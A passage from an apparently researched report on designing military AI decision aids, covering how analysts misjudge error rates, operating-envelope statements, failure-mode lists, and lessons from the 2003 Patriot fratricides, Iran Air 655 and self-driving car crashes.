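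People also find it hard to describe their beliefs in the abstract. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked for the estimate again. They collected nearly 19,000 responses across 79 kinds of task. An interviewer could use the same method with an image aid by asking how likely it is to find a launcher under netting, showing it finding one on an open road, and repeating the question. An analyst whose estimate rises is assuming that success on the road carries over to netting, which the designer can test.

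### What "90% accurate" leads people to expect

Suppose the aid screens 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are launchers. It detects 90 per cent of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the other vehicles. It therefore marks 18 launchers, misses two, and wrongly marks 49 of the 980 other vehicles. Of its 67 alerts, 18 are correct, or about 27 per cent.

A user who hears that the aid is "90% accurate" will probably expect about 60 of those 67 alerts to be right. The vendor may be using the figure honestly, since the aid detects 90 per cent of launchers. Measured as the share of all vehicles classified correctly, the aid's accuracy is even higher, at 94.9 per cent. An aid that never raised an alert would find no launchers but would still score 98 per cent by that measure.

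The share of alerts that are right also varies by sector. If 200 of the 1,000 vehicles were launchers, the same aid would give 180 true alerts and 40 false ones, so 82 per cent of its alerts would be right. An analyst who moved from that sector to a quiet one could easily conclude that the software had broken. It is safer to give her counts for the sector she works in. For the quiet sector, these would be about 67 alerts per 1,000 vehicles, 18 of them right, with two launchers missed.

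An analyst who is told the correct error rate may still expect something different. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures. After seeing a summary of the results, participants bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Someone who expected 90 per cent success and didn't mind risk should have bid up to 45 cents, and someone who expected 50 per cent should have bid up to 25. The average bids were 27 cents after one failure and 21 after five, a fall of 6 cents when the tool's record justified a fall of 20. Participants had to write the tool's instructions, so doubts about their own skill may explain part of the gap. Still, a designer who has told analysts the error rate should ask them again what they expect.

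Whether an error rate matters depends on what the user does with the output. Gadek discusses an aid that counts vehicles in satellite images, using published figures for a detector. About 85 per cent of the objects it marks are vehicles, and it finds 76.4 per cent of the vehicles present. If it reports 114 vehicles at a base and those rates hold there, about 97 of its marks are real, 17 are false, and it has missed another 30. The true number is about 127, so the reported total is only a tenth too low, because the false marks partly offset the misses. That is accurate enough to notice that a base has become busier, but if an officer used the marks to choose which vehicle to strike, about one in seven would be false.

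### Expectations that should stay out of the design

A designer can make the aid worse by giving users what they expect. Suppose the analyst's belief is written into the contract as "nine alerts in ten shall be right". The supplier can comply by raising the alert threshold until the aid marks only ten of the 1,000 vehicles, nine of them launchers. The aid would then miss 11 of the 20 launchers, where the original missed two. To meet the requirement and still detect 18 launchers, the supplier would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, which may not be possible with the sensor.

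Before turning an expectation into a requirement, the designer should establish that the mission needs it and that the aid can meet it in the conditions of use. If the analysts can check 67 alerts in the time available, they don't need nine in ten to be right, and it is far better to correct their belief than to miss nine more launchers.

Users of language models often expect an answer when they need a reference. In another of Gadek's cases, a headquarters orders a "ChatGPT-like" assistant, and an analyst asks it whether prisoner-of-war status applies to paramilitary fighters. Gadek argues that the assistant should guide the analyst to a valid reference document and the right person at headquarters, even though a yes or no is tempting. He admits that a customer who ordered ChatGPT then gets something closer to a search engine. This will disappoint the customer, so it is best addressed during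 the contract negotiation. Gadek let a chatbot draft part of this case, and he marked the performance scores it gave for document summaries as apparently invented.

Users may have expectations that no design can meet. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) point out that someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times knows the odds very well but still can't predict the next toss. They treat an enemy's next move as partly uncertain in the same way. They also compare two messages an aid could display. One is "there is a 90% chance of an uprising". The other states that in 90 per cent of past cases with the same indicators, unrest followed within a given number of weeks. The second is better because it gives the user something to question. It would be better still if it included the number of cases, since 90 per cent could mean nine out of ten or 270 out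 of 300. Probasco and colleagues estimate that there are at most some hundreds of recorded uprisings to learn from.

### Learning when the aid errs

An operator's mental model of an aid is her idea of when it will be right or wrong. She can have an accurate one without knowing how the software works. If she knows that the aid fails on vehicles under netting, she can check those herself and accept its output on the rest.

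*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) was an early experiment on which error patterns people can learn. In each condition, 25 online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Workers could accept Marvin's answer, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or press a button that gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting therefore paid only if Marvin was right more than 80 per cent of the time. Workers could not tell from an object's appearance whether it was defective, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin failed.

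When Marvin failed on one describable class of objects, such as small circles, workers gradually learned to override it for those objects. One worker first distrusted it on small red circles, then wrongly trusted it on small blue ones, and recognised the full pattern only after about 45 rounds. Workers earned less when the pattern had two parts (say, red squares and small circles) and when the objects had more features to consider.

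Workers found irregular errors harder to learn. When Marvin failed on only 70 or 85 per cent of the objects in the class but never outside it, they still improved over time. When it failed on 85 per cent of objects in the class and 15 per cent of all others, their share of correct choices stayed close to half. The incentives probably contributed, because accepting Marvin's answer outside the class was worth only 1 cent on average (a gain of 3.4 cents against a loss of 2.4), so workers had little reason to work out where they could trust it. Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers as likely spam, which may make learning look easier than it was.

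They recommend choosing an aid with simple, regular errors over an equally accurate one with scattered errors, and sometimes over a slightly more accurate one. The drawback for a military buyer is that an enemy can also learn a simple pattern. Gadek suggests that an opponent could fool the satellite counter, perhaps for a few weeks, by painting car shapes on a car park. If analysts know that the aid ignores vehicles under netting, the launcher crews may soon know it too.

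Later researchers tested whether simply telling people where an AI tends to fail helps them use it. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told online workers that an AI was 90 per cent accurate, then had them classify 30 items. Ten of the items came from two groups on which the AI did much worse, and some workers also saw a note giving its accuracy on those groups. The study covered 225 people and three tasks, one of which was classifying satellite images. It found that the notes could raise the combined accuracy of person and AI. People corrected more of the AI's failures in the weak groups and relied on it more elsewhere. The benefit depended on whether they could work out the right answer once they knew the AI was wrong. Ratings of trust and helpfulness did not change significantly.

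Warnings can also lower trust too much. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested a debugging exercise meant to help people judge an AI's performance. The results did not support its hypotheses, and it cautions that showing people a system's weaknesses may leave them with a lasting low opinion of it and lead them to under-rely on it. Cabrera and colleagues limited their notes to two groups of items, which may be why their participants became more willing to use the AI on the other items. A designer should probably name a few serious weaknesses precisely and tell the analyst where the aid does well.

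None of this work repeats the comparison of regular and irregular errors. Anthis and colleagues varied whether the AI failed on easy diagrams or hard ones and found almost no difference in bids (23 cents against 25). They suggest that people may tolerate strange errors as long as the pattern is clear, but leave testing this to future work. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) describes comparisons of error patterns as rare. The advice to prefer regular errors is sensible, but the evidence for it comes largely from experiments in which paid volunteers sorted coloured shapes.

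Vafa and colleagues show mathematically why it matters where people choose to use a system. Its performance in practice is the share of people's questions that it answers correctly, so it depends on which questions they ask. One hypothetical model can do only arithmetic, and its users know this, so they use it only for arithmetic and it is always right. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its users assume it can do all mathematics, and if they use it equally for all three, it is right only two-thirds of the time. In their data, people who had seen a few answers became overconfident about the largest models of the day when the stakes were high. Those models are now old, but an analyst who sees an aid handle a hard case well can still wrongly assume that it will handle an easier one.

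### Updates that raise accuracy and cause more mistakes

Once an operator has learned where an aid fails, a more accurate version can lead her into mistakes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes an experiment with the same assembly-line game, in which Marvin began at 80 per cent accuracy and then received an update. Workers did better after updates that kept to the error pattern they had learned, but worse after updates that introduced new kinds of error, even though Marvin had become more accurate.

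Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility by taking the cases the old version got right and calculating the share that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old aid is right on 800 of 1,000 images, and the analyst has learned to check the other 200 herself without error. The updated aid is right on 850, but only 720 of these are among the original 800. Accuracy has risen from 80 to 85 per cent, and compatibility is 90 per cent. If the analyst keeps her habits, she now accepts 80 wrong answers where she used to accept none, and she wastes time checking 130 images that the aid now gets right.

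Language models have the same problem. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that updates to openly available models made them worse in some respects across a range of tasks, and it proposes a training method that reduces the damage. A buyer can ask the supplier to report each update's compatibility as well as its accuracy, and to list the kinds of case that the aid now handles worse. These reports do not replace retesting the aid.

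How the supplier presents an update also matters. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected a software agent in a simple grid game and then judged whether its new version was better. They all knew that updates could make it worse. When an update had made the agent worse, people who saw both versions replay the situation they had just corrected made the right choice 42.0 per cent of the time, compared with 72.7 per cent for people who saw the situation in which the two versions' scores differed most. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen. The players were not experts and the stakes were tiny, but it would take little effort to show analysts the images on which the old and new versions disagree.

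### A fire detector sent abroad

In Gadek's main case, which is invented, an expectation passes from one organisation to the next. University researchers build a detector for a drone that puts out forest fires, starting from a model trained on public images and adding a limited set of fire pictures. A start-up turns the detector into a product. A defence company then fits it to a small quadcopter that carries cameras and two grenades. The company's test team gathers no new images for the new job, and all the flight trials take place on one nearby airfield. The drone is declared "fit for service".

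An army captain then takes two of the drones abroad to protect a headquarters two kilometres from a village. In patrol mode, the drone alerts a person when it spots somebody, so it works as a decision aid. In interdiction mode, it attacks whatever it spots. The operators had trained on it for two weeks, six months earlier. Gadek writes that the manual "prescribes" flying over populated areas. He presumably means that it forbids this, and the slip shows how easily a written limit can be misstated.

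Gadek's account stops before any accident, but by then several expectations are no longer justified. The researchers expected the detector to look for fires. The buyer took "fit for service" to include service in another country, although the detector had seen only people in grey or black clothes standing on an airfield. The army expected operators to remember the system's finer details after months of poor sleep and weeks without an alert. Everyone seems to have assumed that the captain would rarely choose interdiction mode, although nothing in the design makes that likely.

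To see what a review might catch, Gadek took the role of the company's quality engineer and completed the European Union's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which gives scores from 0 to 5 under seven headings. Technical robustness and safety scored 1.5. The score was low because errors on objects new to the detector were hard to predict, its results were hard to reproduce, and there was no understandable picture of what it was perceiving. The list's recommendations were to match the tests to the reliability required and to tell users what accuracy to expect. Following either would probably have exposed the airfield problem, because nobody could have given an accuracy figure for the village.

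Accountability scored 5 out of 5 because outsiders could audit the system and anyone could report a fault. But Gadek says most if not all of the responsibility would fall on the captain, who had no way of knowing how the detector would treat villagers. The scores come from one man's answers about an imaginary product, so the 1.5 is not a measurement. Gadek also criticises the list for having no questions about the accuracy users expect or the accuracy the testers measured. The interview questions above would cover both.

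One remedy he suggests is that the operator approve or refuse the detector's output most of the time, and switch to full autonomy only in exceptional circumstances, after coming to trust the system. This needs care, because weeks of quiet patrols can build that trust without showing how the detector behaves when a child walks towards the fence.

### The operating envelope on one page

The operating envelope is the set of conditions, data and tasks for which the aid has been tested and approved. Probasco and colleagues offer commanders three groups of questions that help define it.

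Questions of scope cover what the aid is for and where it works. A model trained to spot flooded buildings in Houston may fail in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Probasco and colleagues are especially wary of language models sold as an all-purpose "battle buddy", because users will try them on untested tasks. Questions about data concern whether the training material supports the conclusions. One sensor may send too many reports from a single area, and an enemy will hide the equipment that most needs to be in the training data. The remaining questions deal with human judgement, including how operators understand the output and whether the organisation gives them time to think. Probasco and colleagues offer these questions as advice and did not test them on users.

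The answers should fit on a page that an analyst can keep beside the screen. Cabrera and colleagues kept their notes short and covered only common or serious failures, because earlier findings showed that people ignore constant warnings and lose track of long ones. The example below continues the launcher case, and all its details are invented.

| Entry | Launcher-marking aid, version 3.1 |
|---|---|
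| Use it to | Mark possible rocket launchers in drone video for an analyst to check |
| Do not use it to | Identify people, rank targets or predict where launchers will go |
| Tested in | Daylight and clear air, over roads and open farmland, with one type of camera |
| Not tested in | Towns, snow, smoke or darkness, or against decoys |
| Training data | Images up to May, with very few launchers under netting |
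| What to expect | In 1,000 vehicles with 20 launchers: 67 alerts, 18 of them right, and two launchers missed |
| Known weak points | Marks farm machinery as launchers; misses launchers under netting |
| When unsure | Shows a grey outline without a label |
| What you do | Open the image for every alert. Look for evidence the aid did not use. If there is none, hold the alert |
| Stop and report if | The camera or season changes, or a shift brings twice the usual number of alerts |
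| Who can widen these limits | The accepting authority, after a trial in the new conditions |
| Expires | On 30 September or at the next software update, whichever comes first |

A supplier will most want to leave out the entry on untested conditions, which is the one Gadek's captain most needed. An aid that has not been tested over towns may still work there, but an analyst who uses it over one has no figures to go by, and a commander who orders her to do so is testing it on live targets.

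### Expecting something nobody has used

The interview is meant to record how often an analyst believes the aid will be wrong, because she will act on that belief on the first day. If she has never seen the aid, her first answers are guesses, and a design based on them could be worse than one based on the developers' tests. The tests supply the facts to compare her answers with.

Better answers come from staged trials. The analyst might first work through recorded video for which the designer knows the correct answers, predicting before each item whether the aid will be right. The aid could then run beside the existing process for some weeks, with its output withheld from anyone who can order a strike. After that, one unit might use it in one sector. The designer repeats the four questions after every stage and revises the one-page statement. Probasco and colleagues argue that once an aid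 is in use, commanders should be able to reverse its deployment, should adjust or end it as conditions change, and should keep certifying that the unit can use it properly.

If the analyst gives the same figure at every stage, she may have confirmed her view or just repeated it. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) tries to distinguish this kind of inertia from learning, using data from 240 people who reported their expectations of an AI over repeated tasks. An interviewer can simply ask the analyst what she saw that supports the figure.

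Longer trials in the same conditions cannot replace trials in new ones; the quadcopter could have passed every stage on its airfield. Trials can also create false expectations when the events that matter are rare. If the aid misses one launcher in ten and each trial includes 20 launchers, about one unit in eight will see it find them all (0.9 to the power of 20 is about 0.12) and would finish the trial believing that the aid never misses. The statement should therefore give the number of launchers behind its detection rate, so that the next analyst can see that "found every launcher" refers to 20 launchers on one stretch of farmland.

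## Listing the ways the aid and its operator can fail

The one-page statement beside the analyst's screen has room for only a few weak points, but the team that specifies and tests the aid needs a longer list. That list covers the aid's input data, the equipment around it, the people who use it and the orders they work under. Each entry is a failure mode, a specific way in which the aid, the operator or the two together produce a wrong result. An entry such as "marks grain trailers as rocket launchers at harvest time" is specific enough for a tester to know what to film, whereas "model error" is too vague to test.

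The list below is a starting point. It describes how each failure would show and who is best placed to notice.

| Origin | What goes wrong | Sign | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Stale: the aid uses an old record of a building or unit | The record is older than the latest imagery | Analyst, if the display shows dates |
| Data | Missing: a sensor drops out or never covered the area | One area produces few alerts or none | Supervisor who compares areas |
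| Data | Mislabelled: training images or target records carry wrong names | The aid gets the same kind of object wrong repeatedly | Tester who reads the log of rejections |
| Model | Unfamiliar conditions: new season, terrain or camera | The number of alerts jumps or collapses | Supervisor, tester |
| Model | Deception: decoys or false signals | A different type of sensor does not confirm the alert | Analyst with access to that sensor |
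| Model | Invented content: a language model cites a unit or report that does not exist | Nobody can open the source | Any reader who asks for it |
| Integration | Databases disagree about an object's number, position or identity | Two screens or two crews describe it differently | Crews who compare notes, engineer |
| Integration | Misleading symbols: a guess looks like a fact, or a vital figure is absent | Operators read the same screen in different ways | Tester who watches them work |
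| Operator | Commission: follows wrong advice | Approvals take seconds, and faults planted in a test get through | Trial staff, supervisor |
| Operator | Omission: misses what the aid did not flag | Other sources reveal targets that the log lacks | Analyst who searches a sample unaided |
| Operator | Aversion: rejects sound advice | Later evidence supports many of the rejected recommendations | Whoever reviews rejections |
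| Operator | Lost skill | Work is slow or wrong when the aid is off | Instructor |
| Organisation | Quotas reward the number of targets | Approvals rise as the count falls due | Inspector, legal adviser |
| Organisation | Tempo: recommendations outrun the staff | The queue grows and the time per case shrinks | Supervisor, commander |

An operator looking at a single recommendation will see few of these signs. Most appear in totals or deliberate comparisons, so the last column is also a list of checks to assign. If nobody is responsible for a check, the failure it would reveal could continue for weeks.

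Many signs of failure are ambiguous. Suppose the launcher-marking aid usually raises 67 alerts per 1,000 vehicles and one morning raises 20. The enemy may have left, the lens may have fogged, or the launcher crews may have new camouflage netting. A supervisor can narrow down the cause by pointing the drone at a friendly launcher whose position she knows. If the aid misses it, she should suspect the aid before she reports an empty sector.

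Failures in one row also contribute to failures in others. For example, a quota shortens reviews, and hurried reviewers make more commission errors. The log then shows a high rate of agreement with the aid, which a commander can easily mistake for accuracy.

### When the reviewer repeats the error

Human review is the usual protection against a wrong recommendation, and its value depends on what information the reviewer uses. Suppose an aid wrongly rates 5 per cent of civilian buildings as military, and the analyst who reviews its ratings would also misjudge 5 per cent if working alone. If their errors are unrelated, both will misjudge 0.25 per cent of civilian buildings (0.05 × 0.05), or two or three in every 1,000. If all their errors come from out-of-date records that both use, they will misjudge the same 5 per cent, or 50 in every 1,000.

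Even a few shared errors can greatly increase how often the aid and its operator are wrong together. Suppose each is wrong about 5 per cent of buildings, including one building in a hundred where a stale record misleads both. If the rest of their errors are unrelated, they are wrong together about 1.2 per cent of the time, more than four times the rate for fully independent errors. Adding reviewers who consult the same records cannot bring the rate of joint error below 1 per cent, however careful they are. An outdated entry in a target list, as there apparently was at Minab, can pass any number of reviews by people who trust the list.

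A check may be independent for one failure mode and worthless for another. An analyst who opens the drone image the aid used can see that a "launcher" is really an irrigation pipe, but she would need a newer image or a separate map to find out that the image is six months old or has the wrong coordinates. For each failure mode, the team should list the evidence the aid used and the evidence the reviewer will use, then cross out whatever appears in both. If the reviewer has no evidence left, the review offers no protection against that failure.

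In a common-mode failure, one event disables several safeguards that seemed independent. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, gives the example of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which had backup generators in case it lost outside power and 30-foot walls to keep out floods. In 2011, one earthquake cut the outside power and sent waves more than 40 feet high over the walls, disabling 12 of the 13 generators.

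Independent evidence can come from an operator's own knowledge as well as from another sensor. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he reported a malfunction. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the false alarm. His idea of what a real attack would look like did not depend on the satellites, so their error could not affect it.

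### Two aircraft lost to Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the crews of American Patriot missile batteries defended troops against ballistic missiles and could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. On 23 March 2003, one crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

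As the Tornado started its descent, at about 18,000 feet, the Patriot display showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The software classified objects by their flight profile and other features, including whether they replied to an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The inquiry board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, challenged the object, received no reply and fired. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

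The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew did as they had been taught. They had practised against generic threats instead of false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew reached their battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and had little idea of what else was in the air. They also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted Mode 4 equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had tested the equipment before the flight, but the board found no firm evidence that it had answered any challenge during the mission.

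The board's account suggests that the software's classification, the IFF equipment and the human operator were not independent, although Scharre counts them as three independent systems that failed together. The software classified the Tornado as a missile partly because there was no IFF reply, and the crew then checked that classification by looking for an IFF reply, so one fault in the aircraft affected both the classification and the check. Mode 1 codes, or a data link to headquarters, would have given the crew evidence that the software had not used.

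Ten days later the Army lost control of a launch in a different way. After the Tornado, it had put the launchers on standby but left the fire-control software in automatic mode. On 2 April, probably because of electromagnetic interference, the software reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. According to the trade outlet Breaking Defense, the battalion's tactical director ordered "bring your launchers to ready", meaning that the crew should prepare to fire. Carrying out the order reconnected the launchers to the computer, which launched at once. The launch killed Lieutenant Nathan White in a US Navy F/A-18. Scharre reports that Army investigators could not explain why the missile hit his aircraft, though it may have locked onto the nearest one.

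Breaking Defense also says the battery that shot down the Tornado was in automatic mode, but both Scharre and the British board describe a crew that chose to fire. The Tornado's loss was therefore a commission error, whereas the second case involved a false track and an officer who misunderstood what his own order would do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's largely automatic operation poorly suited to this war. Designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but crews engaged nine ballistic missiles amid 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Even if the software mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile reports would be wrong. The board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. John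 Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, warned that control means little without the training, because an automated system run by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

### Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by military and civilian aircraft. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's memories with the data tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system.

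The tapes showed an aircraft that climbed steadily within its assigned airway and answered IFF challenges only in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use. The crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, and later believed it was diving towards them.

The belief began with an IFF reading. The ship's identification supervisor selected the airliner on his display as it left Bandar Abbas, but the zone from which his equipment picked up IFF replies stayed near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there probably replied with a code that the crew associated with F-14s, and the supervisor announced an F-14. One officer later jumped up and told the captain that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

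When the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending, though the system showed it above 12,000 feet and climbing. He repeated the report at every opportunity, eventually shouting. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the report on without looking at the readout on his own console. The captain was watching the gunboats on a large display that couldn't show altitude. He had known of the aircraft for less than four minutes when he fired.

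Navy medical specialists attributed the false reports to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously bend new information to fit what they expect. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* offers a more mechanical explanation. The system first labelled the airliner track 4474, then changed its label to 4131 to match the one another ship was using, and reused 4474 for an American jet elsewhere over the Gulf. When the captain asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

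The investigation ruled out a mix-up between tracks because no two aircraft carried the same number at once. But its timeline records that an operator selected track 4474 in the last few minutes before the launch, when that number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The ship's report afterwards gave the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although the airliner had been flying at about 380. All of this would fit if the number had passed from one aircraft to the other without belonging to both at the same time. If that is what happened, the false descent was partly an integration failure, and better-rested sailors could have made the same mistake.

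The Aegis data suggested an airliner but didn't prove it, so Kahn and colleagues go too far in saying that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. When Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the investigation, he noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that the sensors gave no clear sign that this was not an F-14. Reviewers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought the captain would probably have fired anyway at an unidentified aircraft that ignored his warnings, while General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

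The captain of the nearby frigate *Sides* saw the aircraft climbing, detected none of an F-14's radar emissions and concluded that it was an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he kept this to himself because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its Aegis radar, had a better picture. Because he overestimated what the other crew could see, his independent check went unused.

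The two accidents call for opposite corrections. The Patriot crew accepted a machine's wrong classification, whereas the *Vincennes* crew overlooked the correct altitude on their display and believed a colleague. Advice to distrust the display might have saved the Tornado, but it would have made the *Vincennes* crew even less likely to use the one figure that could have made them hesitate.

For Patriot, the useful remedies were tighter criteria, practice with false alarms and a link to the wider air picture. After the *Vincennes* accident, the investigating officer recommended an option to show altitude on the large display, an IFF zone that follows the selected aircraft, and exercises in which some targets fly like airliners. Crowe added that a senior officer should confirm any important report that arrives just before firing. A unit that blames both accidents on "human error" and orders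 more vigilance will miss these remedies.

### Severity, probability and control

The team then has to decide which entries on its list deserve the most work. American defence programmes use the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a standard for finding and reducing hazards. The edition in force is the US Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), although a working group from the armed services has since been considering whether to revise or replace it. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, an unofficial guide, notes that the standard covers hazards from AI.

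The team rates each hazard for severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and for probability, from improbable to frequent, then uses a grid to convert the two ratings into a level of risk. For example, staff might strike a civilian building because the aid rated it as military. This hazard is catastrophic because it can kill people. If the aid assesses 1,000 civilian buildings in its service life, the figures given earlier imply that the aid and an independent reviewer will both misjudge two or three of them. If the reviewer shares the aid's data, both will misjudge 50. Under the standard, an event that happens several times in a system's life is "probable" and one that happens often is "frequent". A catastrophic hazard is a high risk on the grid in either case, so the risk level doesn't show the twentyfold improvement from using an independent reviewer. The team should therefore record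 the expected number of errors next to the rating.

New software has no history of failures from which to estimate a probability, so for software the standard combines severity with a control category. The category depends on how much the software controls and on what could stop a fault in time. Together, severity and category determine how thoroughly the developers must examine the software.

| Control category | What the software does | Work required if a failure could kill |
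|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment, with no chance for anyone to detect a fault and intervene | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety tests |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such equipment but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information that an operator must act on at once | The same as for category 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Gives commands that someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | The same, without analysis of the code |
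| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but avoiding an accident does not require the operator to act | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety tests |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no part in anything hazardous | None |

The same aid can fall into different categories in different units. Suppose one unit has six hours to consider each building and can check the aid's rating against a drone picture from that morning and a report from somebody on the ground, neither of which the aid used. Those are two independent safeguards on a critical decision, so category 3 fits, though a strict assessor might want more than two. In another unit, the approving officer has two minutes and can consult only the database that the aid used. The display now calls for an immediate decision and nothing else would stop a wrong rating, so the aid belongs in category 2 at best. A commander who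 shortens the review is therefore using the aid in a way for which its developers may not have done the required analysis.

Suppliers have a reason to prefer category 4, because they can argue that the aid merely informs and that no strike happens if the officer does nothing. That is true only where staff approve recommendations rarely and deliberately. Where they approve nearly everything, somebody has to reject the recommendation to prevent a wrong strike.

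The standard also fits learned models imperfectly. Their behaviour comes mostly from training data and numerical weights, so an engineer could read every line of code and still not know why the aid rates a school as a barracks. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) gives programmes guidance on the software work, but it predates the use of language models in these aids. For a learned model, engineers have to rely on tests under the conditions on the failure list for much of what they would learn from code analysis in older software.

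### What self-driving cars can and cannot teach

Armed forces seldom publish their failures. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) instead uses self-driving cars as evidence of how AI fails in practice, because American companies must report crashes that happen while a car is driving itself. Cummings sorts the crashes in California in 2023 into four kinds. Half involved possible false detections, in which the car braked for an obstacle that wasn't there and another vehicle hit it from behind. Another 33 per cent followed unexpected actions by other people. Missed detections caused 10 per cent and bad plans 7 per cent. Cummings says designers had anticipated only the last two kinds, which together make up 17 per cent of the crashes.

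The figure for false detections is probably too high. Cummings writes that about 30 per cent of crashes between human drivers are also rear-end collisions, so some of the self-driving cars may have braked for good reason in front of an inattentive driver. She also writes that researchers had long known the sensors could detect obstacles that did not exist. The designers seem to have missed that when a car brakes for such an obstacle, the car behind may have no time to stop. A team listing an aid's failures should therefore also consider how the next person will have to react to each one.

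Cummings's comparison with cars is weaker for aids that only advise, because she is writing about AI inside weapons, which move too fast for human oversight. A car that detects a phantom obstacle brakes immediately, but an aid that detects a phantom launcher leads to no strike until somebody approves one. The proportions of phantom and missed detections will not carry over from cars either. When a car misses a gate or a pole, it hits it and somebody counts the failure, but a launcher that the aid missed may leave no such trace. A wrong strike may also stay hidden, since the staff who would assess it may rely on the same mistaken intelligence. Military users will therefore learn about their aids' failures more slowly than car companies do, and from a more distorted sample.

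Other parts of the comparison hold up well. A model that has learned from past examples can fail when events differ from them, whether or not it controls a vehicle. In war, unexpected actions by other people include deliberate deception, which a self-driving car in San Francisco rarely faces. Cummings's main recommendation, to test in physical conditions as well as in simulation, applies fully to an aid, because a simulator contains only the surprises that its programmers thought of. Her case against language models is more dated, since it relies partly on tests of GPT-4, and her claim that language models cannot do mathematics reliably no longer holds for newer ones. Invented content still belongs on the list, because one false sentence in a briefing can mislead its readers.

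### Accidents that no list contains

If designers failed to foresee most of the crashes in a field as closely watched as self-driving cars, a military team's list is unlikely to be complete. According to Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, which Scharre applies to weapons, no team could list every way that certain systems can fail. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways operators cannot follow, and tightly coupled, so one fault triggers the next before anyone can intervene.

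Perrow's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaking seal caused two cooling pumps to shut down. Somebody had left a valve closed in the emergency cooling system, and a repair tag covered the light that would have revealed it. A pressure-release valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this happened within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one. Engineers could have listed each fault in advance, but they could hardly have listed this combination.

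Safety measures can create new combinations of conditions that cause failure. The Army put Patriot's launchers on standby in response to the Tornado shootdown, which meant that an order to get ready acted as an order to fire. Frequent use also makes rare events likely. The Defense Science Board estimated that possible encounters between Patriot units and friendly aircraft numbered in the millions, so a fault with a one-in-a-million chance per encounter could be expected to occur more than once.

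Scharre argues that a weapon that waits for human approval has a natural fail-safe. By the same reasoning, a decision aid is less tightly coupled than an autonomous weapon. That depends on the time available for approval, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute.

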